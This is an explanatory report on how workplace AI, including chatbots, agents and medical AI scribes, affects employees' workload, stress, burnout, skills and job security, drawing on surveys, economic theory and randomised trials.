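# How AI at work affects employees' workload, stress, skills and job security

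## What employee wellbeing means and how AI enters a job

Employee wellbeing is how workers fare at work and as a result of it. Researchers measure it mainly by asking workers about their satisfaction, engagement, stress, burnout and health. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and employers soon began giving their staff generative AI, software that produces text or computer code on request. Employers adopt these tools to raise output, and often say they will also spare staff repetitive work. Output can rise whether the work gets easier or harder, so productivity studies alone cannot show how employees fare.

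A caseworker who handles complaints at an insurance company might spend half of each day on routine letters, such as acknowledgements, requests for documents and explanations of a refusal. If her employer brings in an AI assistant, a letter that took her twenty minutes might take five, most of which she spends checking the draft. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, an article from the polling company Gallup on the second quarter of 2026, Kemp found that 51% of US employees who use AI at work use it for writing and editing, more than for any other purpose. Doctors see a similar change with ambient AI scribes, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check.

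How this affects the caseworker's wellbeing depends on what work replaces the drafting, whether she can still write a difficult letter herself after two years of correcting AI drafts, and whether her job is safe now that the department needs fewer hours to answer its letters.

Her manager may fill the freed time by raising the daily quota, or she may start handling several cases at once and finish them in the evening. Researchers call this work intensification, which means more effort, a faster pace or more simultaneous tasks within the working day, or work spreading into other hours. If she takes longer breaks instead, she gains on-the-job leisure, which is paid time at work that she does not spend working. She may also do other tasks. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, 27% of people who use AI for work said it had replaced some of their tasks and 21% said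 it had led them to take on new ones, according to the National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change*. Spending less time on a task does not necessarily reduce strain. Frequent AI users in the US told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort or collaboration, according to Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*.

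### What the questionnaires measure

Research on AI at work relies on a few measures. The questions below are typical in style, but exact wording varies between questionnaires.

| Measure | What it captures | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | A person's overall verdict on the job, including pay and management | All things considered, how satisfied are you with your job? |
| Work engagement | Energy, enthusiasm and absorption in the work | How often do you feel bursting with energy at work? |
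| Stress | Tension or strain at present | How often do you feel stressed at work? |
| Burnout | Lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work | Do you feel burned out by your job? |
| Work exhaustion | The exhaustion in burnout, measured without the detachment | Over the past two weeks, how emotionally exhausted have you felt at work? |

Burnout figures need the most care to interpret. Some researchers ask a single question and count everyone above a cut-off as burned out, while others average the answers to a dozen or more questions. Two hospitals with equally tired staff could therefore report quite different burnout rates.

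These measures can also move in opposite directions in the same person. With the routine letters gone, the caseworker spends her day on disputed claims and distressed customers. She may find the work more engaging but also more exhausting, and her satisfaction could still fall because her quota went up and her pay did not. The job demands-resources model, a standard theory of strain and motivation at work, allows for such combinations because it treats the demands of a job separately from the resources that help people do it. A study that finds staff are happier therefore doesn't show that they are less tired. Stress can also ease within a week of a lighter inbox, whereas burnout builds and fades over months, so a short study may detect a change in stress but miss any change in burnout.

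### Skill and security

Suppose the assistant fails for a week. If the caseworker used to write good letters unaided but now struggles because AI has been writing them for her, she has undergone deskilling. A recruit who joined after the assistant arrived may struggle just as badly because AI did the tasks he would have practised on, so he never learned to write the letters. This is failure to acquire skill. To detect deskilling, researchers need to test experienced people without AI before they start using it and again afterwards. The recruit has no earlier ability to measure, so it is more useful to compare him with learners who practised without AI. The remedies differ too, since an expert might need only occasional practice while a beginner needs full training.

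Job insecurity, the risk a worker perceives, also takes two forms. One is fear of losing the job itself, which Gallup measures by asking US employees how likely it is that AI or automation will eliminate their job within five years. The other is fear of losing the parts of the job that a person values. The caseworker may be certain that the insurer will keep her but still dread the change if she liked composing careful letters and will be left checking drafts. She would answer "not likely" to Gallup's question, and a researcher who asked nothing else would count her as secure.

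### Exposure and actual use

Many claims about AI and jobs rest on AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or help with an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. AI adoption is actual use by a worker or workplace, as reported by people or recorded in software logs. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out that exposure measures capture whether automating a task is feasible but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide how likely and how fast adoption is. A high exposure score also doesn't show whether AI will help workers or replace them.

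In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) measured the gap between exposure to AI and its adoption across Europe. The data come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, for which the EU agency Eurofound interviewed about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries. Interviewers asked whether people used artificial intelligence at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and named ChatGPT among the examples. Twelve per cent said yes. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

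Henseke measured exposure with an index built from the tasks that workers report in an international survey of adult skills. Language models rated whether AI could meaningfully shorten each task, and an occupation's score is the share of its jobs that rank among the most exposed fifth of all jobs. In the least exposed fifth of the European workforce, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Exposure strongly predicted use, but about three in four of the most exposed workers were not knowingly using AI in 2024, so a study that treated everyone in an exposed occupation as a user would have misclassified most of them.

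Henseke compared people in the same occupational group and found that exposure to AI was more likely to lead to use among workers with a degree, with more abstract tasks, and with more say in how their organisation runs. In the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI. Differences in uptake between countries mainly reflected how many of their workers spend most of the day at a computer. Once Henseke allowed for that, national output per worker explained nothing more.

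The European figures are now old. In the United States, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of running survey results, shows that in August 2026, 53% of employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. A year earlier, these figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use in August 2026 was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, compared with 8% to 17% in most other industries.

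Other surveys give different figures, partly because they define AI use differently. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 and defined users as workers who use AI for their work at least once a month, which 45% did. In Europe, Henseke notes, a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025 found that 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" in the past year, well over twice the share in the face-to-face interviews. The broader phrase probably covered more than generative AI.

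Counting users also overstates how much of the working day involves AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports estimates from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which is based on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents used generative AI for their jobs, but that use accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, users spend about 14% of their working time using AI, or five and a half hours in a forty-hour week. The average user still works most of the week without AI, which is a reason to expect modest average effects on wellbeing, though the effects on heavy users could be quite different.

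### Comparing users with non-users

Comparing how happy AI users and other workers are can mislead us about whether AI is good for workers, because the two groups may already have differed in other ways. This problem is called selection. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in a large US study of job quality, AI users were more likely to already hold quality jobs. Gallup, which helped design the study, defines a quality job as one that offers fair pay, safety and respect, room to grow, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. Only 41% of US workers have such a job, and those who do tend to be more satisfied. AI users could therefore be more satisfied than other workers even if AI had done nothing for them.

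Randomised trials deal with this by assigning the tool at random. When assignment isn't random, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters. Suppose the insurer gives the assistant only to its Leeds office, and both Leeds and York rate their stress from 0 to 10 before and after. Leeds goes from 6.0 to 5.4, and York from 5.0 to 4.8. York's stress fell by 0.2 points without AI, perhaps because a busy season ended, so that amount is subtracted from Leeds's fall of 0.6, and the estimated effect of the assistant is a reduction of 0.4 points. Comparing only the final scores would hide this reduction, because Leeds is still more stressed than York, while crediting AI with the whole fall in Leeds would overstate it.

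That estimate is correct only if stress in the two offices would have changed by the same amount without AI. If Leeds got the assistant because it had an unusual backlog, stress there might have dropped anyway as the backlog cleared.

To compare results from different questionnaires, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a measure across people. If stress scores in these offices have an SD of 2 points, a fall of 0.4 points is 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, a worker who started in the middle and whose score fell by that much would end up less stressed than about 58% of her colleagues had been. She would notice some difference, but not a large one.

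In Henseke's data, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. These differences remained after adjustment for occupation, industry, country and personal characteristics. AI may have changed these users' jobs, but selection could also explain the differences, since people whose jobs were already changing may have been more likely to take up AI.

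To separate the two explanations, Henseke took only workers who use a computer, grouped them by broad occupation and country, and compared the groups. Where AI use was 10 points higher, reports of lost tasks were about 1.9 points higher. The difference shrank to about 0.3 points once Henseke accounted for some occupations changing faster than others in every country. Henseke then replaced each group's actual AI use with the use predicted from the occupation's exposure to AI and the country's general level of adoption, and found no detectable effect on lost or new tasks.

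This does not prove that AI changed nothing, because the final estimates are imprecise and may still partly reflect general digitalisation. Henseke also allows that firms at that early stage may have been fitting AI into existing routines without changing anyone's list of tasks. Still, the 13-point gap remained after many adjustments but not after a better comparison, and surveys in which AI users report more satisfaction or stress are open to the same doubt.

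### From chatbots to agents

The caseworker's assistant is a chatbot. She pastes in a complaint, reads the draft it returns and decides what to do with it, and the chatbot does nothing more until she types again. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and carries out a long series of steps towards it, using other software. Given the morning's complaints, an agent could look up each policy, check the payment records, write and file the letters, and set aside the cases that need a person. It might run for minutes or hours before she looks at the result.

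Her work then changes again. She gives instructions, waits, checks the results and answers for mistakes in letters she did not write, possibly with several agents running at once. She might gain idle time, or spend the day switching between half-finished jobs. She also gets less practice than before, because she no longer makes even the decisions between steps.

Most data on wellbeing date from before AI agents spread. Eurofound did most of its interviews in the first half of 2024. Kemp reported that in Gallup's 2025 data, more than six in ten people who used AI at work used chatbots or virtual assistants, and 14% used coding assistants. Kemp also found that even in the second quarter of 2026, only 16% of AI users used it for automation, which need not involve agents. Wellbeing findings from those years mostly describe people who ask a chatbot questions and edit its answers, so they may be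 a poor guide to the working day of someone who supervises agents.

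## What theory predicts about saved time, effort, skill and security

Most theories that researchers apply to AI at work are older than generative AI. Psychologists built some to explain why certain jobs wear people out, and economists built others to explain effort, pay and the effects of computers. The theories predict different outcomes when AI saves an hour of work. Data can help decide between them if each theory rules out some outcomes.

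### Demands, resources and control

The job demands-resources model sorts the features of any job into demands and resources. Demerouti and Bakker (2011), in *The Job Demands–Resources model*, define job demands as the aspects of work that require sustained effort and therefore strain people physically or psychologically, such as high work pressure or irregular hours. Job resources are the aspects that help people reach their goals, reduce the demands on them, or help them learn and grow. Autonomy, feedback, supportive colleagues and job security are all resources.

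Job demands and resources affect people through separate processes. Heavy demands without enough recovery exhaust people and harm their health, while resources make them more engaged. Resources can also reduce the strain that demands cause, and they seem to increase engagement most when demands are high. Among Finnish teachers, for example, appreciation and a good working climate increased engagement most where pupils behaved badly.

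An AI assistant can be both a resource and a demand. It helps the insurance caseworker when it gives her a usable first draft while sixty complaints are waiting, but it adds to her work when she has to learn how to instruct it, check its drafts for invented policy terms, and apologise to customers for the errors she missed. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* likewise describes AI as saving time and mental effort while adding cognitive, learning and adaptation demands. The balance depends partly on the software and partly on the employer, who decides whether she gets time to learn and whether her quota goes up.

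This flexibility makes the model easy to apply and hard to refute. Researchers can call AI a demand if they find its users exhausted and a resource if they find them engaged. To test the model, they need to decide in advance which features of the tool are demands and measure them separately. The model then predicts that time spent checking and correcting goes with exhaustion, that useful help goes with engagement, and that checking exhausts people less when they have good support. It would cast doubt on the model if support made no difference, or if people who spent months on heavy checking were no more tired than their colleagues. Some studies test only half of the model. *From threat to strength*, a study of accounting and finance employees, acknowledges that AI can take effort to learn and create pressure to adapt, but it focuses on motivation, so it cannot show how much strain those demands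 cause.

Some demands also motivate people. Demerouti and Bakker describe research on two samples, of 261 and 441 people, that separated obstacles, which get in the way of a goal, from challenges, which stretch a person. Obstacles went with more exhaustion and less vigour, while challenges went with more vigour and had no link to exhaustion. A disputed claim might be a challenge for the caseworker, and correcting the same mistake in forty drafts is probably an obstacle. But Demerouti and Bakker found the evidence for this distinction insufficient, and a mental load that motivates people in one job may wear them out in another.

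The demand-control model is older and narrower. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, Karasek (1979) argued that strain depends on both job demands and decision latitude, which is how much say people have over their work and how much they use their skills. A job with high demands is high-strain if latitude is low and active if latitude is high. A job with low demands is passive if latitude is low and low-strain if latitude is high.

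The same assistant could move the caseworker into any of the four job types. If her manager raises the quota and requires her to send the AI's draft unless she can justify a change, her job becomes high-strain. If the quota rises but she is free to use or ignore the tool, her job is closer to active. If she has that freedom and the quota doesn't change, it is low-strain. If she only has to approve the AI's letters at an easy pace, it is passive.

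Karasek also predicted that people in active jobs would develop new abilities, while those in passive jobs would become less active and solve fewer problems. A stress questionnaire would not detect this decline, because the caseworker who approves letters all day may feel relaxed.

Karasek tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. By his estimates, 43% of US men in the most strained tenth of jobs had relatively severe symptoms of depression, against 17% in the least strained tenth. The Swedish figures were 30% and 11%. Swedish men whose jobs became more strained between 1968 and 1974 also tended to develop symptoms, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because anxious men ended up in strained jobs. Karasek left women out, arguing that housework complicated the relationship between their jobs and their mental health.

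There was only moderate evidence that high demands and low latitude together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If the effects only add up, more say over the tool would help the caseworker equally at any quota, but if they interact, it would help her most when the quota is high. Either way, more latitude should reduce strain even if the workload stays the same. The model would be wrong if AI users with equal workloads were equally strained whether or not they could overrule the tool.

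*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that firms with identical tools get very different results depending on how they design the work, and above all on who has the authority to make decisions. Only 14 of the 120 papers in the accompanying review dealt with decision authority, so the argument currently rests more on theory than on data.

### Where the saved time goes

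Neither model tracks hours. Suh and Oh (2026) do so in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, using a simple framework in which workers value what their pay can buy, leisure, and how fulfilling their tasks are. They define fulfilment as the average fulfilment rating of a worker's tasks, weighted by the hours spent on each.

Suppose one of the caseworker's colleagues spends 4 hours a week drafting routine letters, which he rates 2 out of 10 for fulfilment, and 36 hours on other work, which he rates 6. AI halves the drafting time but adds half an hour of checking, which he rates 3. That frees 1.5 hours a week, and the effect on his average fulfilment rating depends on how he spends them.

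| Use of the freed 1.5 hours | Calculation | Average fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | (4×2 + 36×6) ÷ 40 | 5.60 |
| Breaks | (2×2 + 0.5×3 + 36×6) ÷ 38.5 | 5.75 |
| More AI drafting and checking, in the same proportion | (3.2×2 + 0.8×3 + 36×6) ÷ 40 | 5.62 |
| Work rated 8 | (2×2 + 0.5×3 + 36×6 + 1.5×8) ÷ 40 | 5.84 |

If he drafts more letters, he produces 60% more than before, but his week is hardly more fulfilling. All the changes are small because AI affects only a tenth of his week. The caseworker spends half her time on routine letters. With the same ratings and proportions, her average would rise from 4.00 to 5.19 if she moved to work rated 8, but only to 4.10 if she drafted more letters.

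The result for breaks depends on how fulfilment is calculated. The colleague's average rises because disliked work now makes up less of his working time, although he does no more of the work he likes. Suh and Oh describe an average, but their equation adds up hours times ratings without dividing by total hours. Under that equation, his fulfilment falls slightly, from 224 to 221.5, and he benefits only from the extra leisure, which the framework counts separately.

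A tool can save time and still make the job worse if it takes over a task the worker enjoys. Suppose instead that he spends the 4 hours composing difficult letters, which he rates 9, and everything else stays the same. His average rating starts at 6.30. After AI halves the composing time and adds the checking, the average falls to 6.12 if he spends the 1.5 hours saved on breaks. Even if he spent them on work rated 10, it would reach only 6.26.

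AI can also fail to save time. In Suh and Oh's notation, AI changes a worker's efficiency at a task from τ to (1 + α)τ − κ, where α is the gain in speed and κ is the efficiency lost to writing prompts, checking and coordinating with others. If the colleague's original efficiency is 1, halving his drafting time makes α equal to 1 and would double his efficiency to 2. But with half an hour of checking, 4 hours of work now takes 2.5, so his efficiency is only 1.6 and κ is 0.4. If checking took more than 2 hours, he would be slower with AI than without it.

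Suh and Oh expect salaried workers with fixed quotas to take much of the time they save as leisure on the job, because producing more would not raise their pay, and their survey of Korean workers found almost no correlation between time saved and output. The framework would lose support if people with fixed quotas raised their output as much as people paid by results. It would also lose support if, among workers who save equal amounts of time, those who lose tasks they enjoyed were just as satisfied as those who lose tasks they disliked.

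### Why a faster tool can lead to more effort

Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, show how AI could instead lengthen the working day. They draw on principal-agent theory, the study of how one party, such as an employer, gets another to act in its interest when it cannot directly observe the other's effort. They start from a 1987 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

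In the standard version, a worker chooses how much effort, *e*, to put in. Her output is *m* × *e* plus or minus luck, where *m* is her productivity and *s*² measures how much luck varies. The employer sees her output but cannot tell how much of it came from luck. Her pay is a fixed sum plus a share, *b*, of her output. The burden of effort is *ce*²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last, and *r* measures how much she dislikes uncertain pay.

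An extra unit of effort earns her *bm* and costs her *ce*. She therefore raises her effort until the two are equal:

*e* = *bm* / *c*

The employer could get more effort by raising *b*, but this would also make her pay depend more on luck, and she would want compensation for the risk. The share that best balances effort against risk is:

*b* = *m*² / (*m*² + *rcs*²)

With every quantity set at 1, her share and her effort are both 0.50. If AI raises her productivity to 1.2, her share rises to 0.59 and her effort to 0.71, because each hour now produces more and the employer gains from rewarding output more strongly. If productivity stays at 1 but the noise *s*² halves, both share and effort rise to 0.67. An assistant that records how many letters she finishes, and how many her manager sends back, could have this effect even if nobody bought it to monitor her. If AI instead replaces the part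 of the work where her own effort mattered and her productivity drops to 0.8, her effort falls to 0.31.

Effort in this model can mean several things. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) cautions against taking the word literally, since the agent might equally be a doctor treating a patient or a chief executive serving a board. Jiang and colleagues equate effort with working hours, but it could also mean working faster or paying closer attention, so unchanged hours alone do not prove that effort is unchanged.

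Working harder doesn't have to leave the caseworker worse off, because AI also creates more value to share. When her productivity rises from 1 to 1.2, the joint gain to her and the employer, net of her effort and risk, grows from 0.25 to 0.42. The fixed part of her pay determines who gets the increase. If she has no better option elsewhere, the employer can set the fixed part so that her total pay only just makes up for the extra effort and risk. She then works over 40% harder and is no better off than before. If rival insurers want to hire her, or a union negotiates for her, she can claim part of the gain.

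In this simple version, bargaining power determines who gains but doesn't affect effort, because a larger fixed sum does not change what she earns from an extra hour. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is often unrealistic, since people tend to want more leisure as they become better off. When the model includes this preference, workers who share in the gains reduce their hours, while workers who get no share have less reason to do so. If competing insurers use AI to lower their prices, most of the benefit goes to customers, leaving little for staff.

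The theory therefore predicts that hours will rise most where a few employers dominate hiring and where firms compete hard for customers. Better monitoring should affect employees much more than the self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them, while higher productivity should affect both. The theory would be wrong about the cause if hours rose by the same amount in all these settings. In US time diaries, Jiang and colleagues found longer hours in occupations more exposed to AI, but workers in those occupations don't necessarily use it.

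This looks like the opposite of what Suh and Oh expect because the two accounts mostly concern different ways of rewarding people. A worker with a secure salary and a fixed quota gets almost nothing for extra output, so she has little reason to give up a break. She has good reason to fill the time if bonuses, promotion or keeping her job depend on output. Researchers could test this by giving the same tool to workers under both arrangements.

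### How skills fade or fail to form

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, an American writer and former coppersmith, made the best-known argument that technology degrades work. He argued that employers use machines and close management to separate planning from execution, so that managers and engineers design the work and workers carry out simple steps. Because those steps take little training, the employer can pay less for them and more easily replace anyone who objects. At the insurer, a few specialists and an AI system would decide what each letter should contain, and the caseworkers would only send it.

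Braverman's argument is mainly about how much skill a job requires. That can drop overnight, before the caseworker has lost any ability, so it is different from deskilling in the sense of lost ability. His argument also depends on employers gaining from simpler jobs, and they do not always gain. An insurer whose staff can no longer handle an unusual complaint may lose customers and court cases. As a general law, his claim predicts that jobs will require less skill and give workers less say wherever employers adopt AI. If many jobs came to require more skill and give workers more say, the law would be false, although it could still describe particular employers.

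*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how people can lose skills even if nobody wants them to. It is about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need practice to be able to take over. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

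Even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the employer installed a computer because its judgement is better than the operator's, the operator has no good standard for checking its decisions. Checking can also add work. In a study Bainbridge cites, operators with computer help performed worse because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

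These arguments fit some uses of office AI better than others. A caseworker who edits a chatbot's draft reads every line, can usually tell whether it is right, and rarely has to react within seconds. If an agent instead handles two hundred complaints overnight and makes a serious mistake in one of them, her position is more like the plant operator's. As the agent gets more reliable, she gets less practice and has less reason to stay alert. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

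The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge (2025)* adds an economic reason to expect that later workers will fail to acquire skills. In its model, novices learn by working for experts, and each expert hires one novice for every task in a job that machines cannot do. If the number of tasks that machines can do rises from 4 to 7 out of 10, each expert hires three novices instead of six. Unless more experts start hiring, half of the places where novices could learn disappear.

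If Bainbridge's argument applies to AI, experienced people who have relied on AI for a long time should do worse without it than they did before they started using it, and worse than similar colleagues who kept practising. The loss should be greatest on the tasks they handed over most often. Regular practice should prevent it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. If experts performed just as well unaided after a year or two with AI, the argument would be wrong about that skill.

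Bainbridge also linked skill to wellbeing. A monitoring job can be very boring but carry great responsibility, and give the worker no chance to gain or keep the skills it requires. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

### Which part of the job AI takes over

Braverman expected employers to strip skill out of jobs. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation can raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks it removes. In their model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain, and more expert people can do the work of less expert people but not the reverse. If automation removes the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the easiest tasks, everyone left has to be good at the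 hard ones, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls.

Their main example compares two kinds of clerk in the United States between 1980 and 2018, both of whom lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as basic bookkeeping and were left mostly with solving problems. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and were left largely with counting, stocking and weighing. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Thompson said that satellite navigation had similarly made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, so there are now many more drivers, on lower pay.

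Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They scored each task's expertise from its written description, assuming that rare, specialised words indicate specialised knowledge. Occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, whatever the effect on expertise.

If AI takes over the caseworker's routine letters and leaves her the disputed claims, her pay should rise relative to other jobs. Colleagues who were good at routine letters but cannot resolve disputes may have to leave. If AI instead settles the disputes and leaves her to enter data and reassure customers, the insurer can hire from a much larger pool. She might keep her job but lose her pay advantage and the work she valued. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always raises total output but never benefits everyone.

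The prospect of either change could affect her before it happens. Demerouti and Bakker count job security as a resource, so losing it should reduce her engagement even if the assistant makes her day easier. Insecurity is also associated with poorer health.

The figures for 1980 to 2018 do not fit well with the idea that technology lowers skill requirements everywhere, but they concern earlier computers. They also compare occupations rather than follow individual workers. Accounting clerks' average pay may have risen partly because lower-paid clerks left, which would raise the average even if nobody who stayed got a raise.

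The employment prediction also assumes that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Autor and Thompson accept that accounting clerks may instead have declined in number because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. The insurer could face the same limit, since cheaper replies will not make policyholders complain more often. The department could then need fewer people whichever part of the job AI takes.

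Some early evidence fits the prediction about pay. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI (2026)*, Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) studied job postings in 39 countries and found slightly higher wages in jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI, over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The theory also predicts that employment in those jobs will fall relative to others, and that it will rise in jobs where AI has taken over the expert tasks.

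## Randomised trials of AI note-taking among doctors

Medical note-taking is the clearest test so far of whether AI can relieve people of repetitive work. Doctors write a note after almost every visit, and many dislike doing it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.3 hours of documentation for every 8 hours of patient care. Patient-record software logs how long clinicians spend on notes, so researchers don't have to rely on memory. They can also measure strain with established burnout questionnaires, and hospitals can give an AI scribe to some doctors while others wait.

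If note-writing wears doctors down, the job demands-resources model predicts that an AI scribe will make them less exhausted. It doesn't predict that they will find their work more fulfilling, because the scribe removes a demand rather than adding a resource.

### From conversation to note

Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* how an AI scribe works in the clinics of UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The clinician asks the patient for consent, starts a recording on a phone and conducts the visit as usual. The software turns the conversation into a draft note and sends it to the patient's record. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the draft in Stanford's emergency department arrives within minutes in four parts: the patient's history, the physical examination, the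 results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician edits the draft and confirms in the note that she has reviewed it.

A doctor who uses an AI scribe has to check its draft note for omissions and for things nobody said. She also has to add whatever the microphone could not pick up, such as a rash she saw but did not mention aloud. In the United States, the note must also support the diagnoses that the clinic bills for. During a pilot at UW Health, staff simplified the note template and removed an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses. The scribe had not malfunctioned, but clinicians had lost a reminder they relied on, and the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. It recovered only after staff restored the list and retrained the users.

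### What the trials found

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health in Los Angeles to receive Microsoft's DAX Copilot, receive a competing scribe called Nabla, or work as usual. The trial lasted two months, from November 2024 to January 2025. Physicians with DAX used it in only 33.5% of visits, and those with Nabla used it in only 29.5%.

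The table compares each scribe group with the control group. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
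| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

The published abstract gives the exhaustion figure for DAX as 0.32, which would mean exhaustion rose. This must be a misprint, because 0.32 lies outside its confidence interval. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also reports a fall of 0.27 for the two scribes combined.

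The time savings were small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using Nabla, an AI scribe, spent an average of 4 minutes 30 seconds on each note before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla accounts for only about 23 seconds of the drop. That average includes visits where doctors didn't use the scribe. If Nabla made no difference to those, it saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted.

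DAX saved no detectable time, but its users' strain fell at least as much as Nabla users' did. Lukac and colleagues consider the improvements in strain provisional because they designed the trial mainly to measure note time.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at UW Health with wellbeing as the main outcome. It included 66 clinicians (48 physicians, and the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants). Three randomly chosen groups started using a scribe called Abridge at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison for those who had started. Clinicians used Abridge for a median of 71% of notes, much more than at UCLA.

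Scores for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is about 0.6 SD, based on the variation within groups at the start, which is a large effect for a single piece of software. The share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. The last group to get the scribe was more burned out at the start than the other two, which could exaggerate the benefit, but the analysis adjusted for each clinician's usual level, which should have removed much of this imbalance.

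Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04) in the Wisconsin trial, according to a review by Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. If the scribe had no effect on fulfilment, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The result missed the trial's threshold for significance, because the researchers had two main outcomes and split the usual 5% threshold between them, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. The trial was also too small to detect a modest gain reliably. Its designers had planned for effects of 0.44 standard deviations, and fulfilment rose by only about 0.2. The result fits the prediction that scribes reduce exhaustion more than they increase fulfilment, but it doesn't rule out a real gain in both.

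A third trial, from Duke University, tested two scribes in a crossover design, in which each participant works under different conditions in turn (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*). *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026), a review of the research, reports that burnout and time spent on notes both fell.

### Why strain can fall when little time is saved

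Saved time may explain part of the relief in Wisconsin. Clinicians there spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day, even after Afshar and Baumann excluded extreme readings. Time spent on records outside working hours did not fall significantly once they excluded extreme readings from that measure too. DAX saved hardly any time at UCLA, so saved time is a poor explanation for its results there.

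Scribes may instead make the work less mentally demanding. A doctor who uses one no longer has to type while listening or remember the whole conversation, even if she spends just as long on the note. Ten of the Wisconsin clinicians, interviewed after the trial, described paying more attention to patients and feeling less mental strain. AI drafts of replies to patients' messages seem to have a similar effect. In one study that Sucharitrak reviews, which had no control group, the drafts saved no time, but physicians reported less workload and exhaustion.

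Doctors' expectations could produce the same pattern. All the doctors in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and they rated their own strain. Those who had hoped for relief may have reported it, while those in the control group may have felt more burdened because they had missed out. This would also explain why DAX and Nabla had similar effects on strain even though only Nabla saved time.

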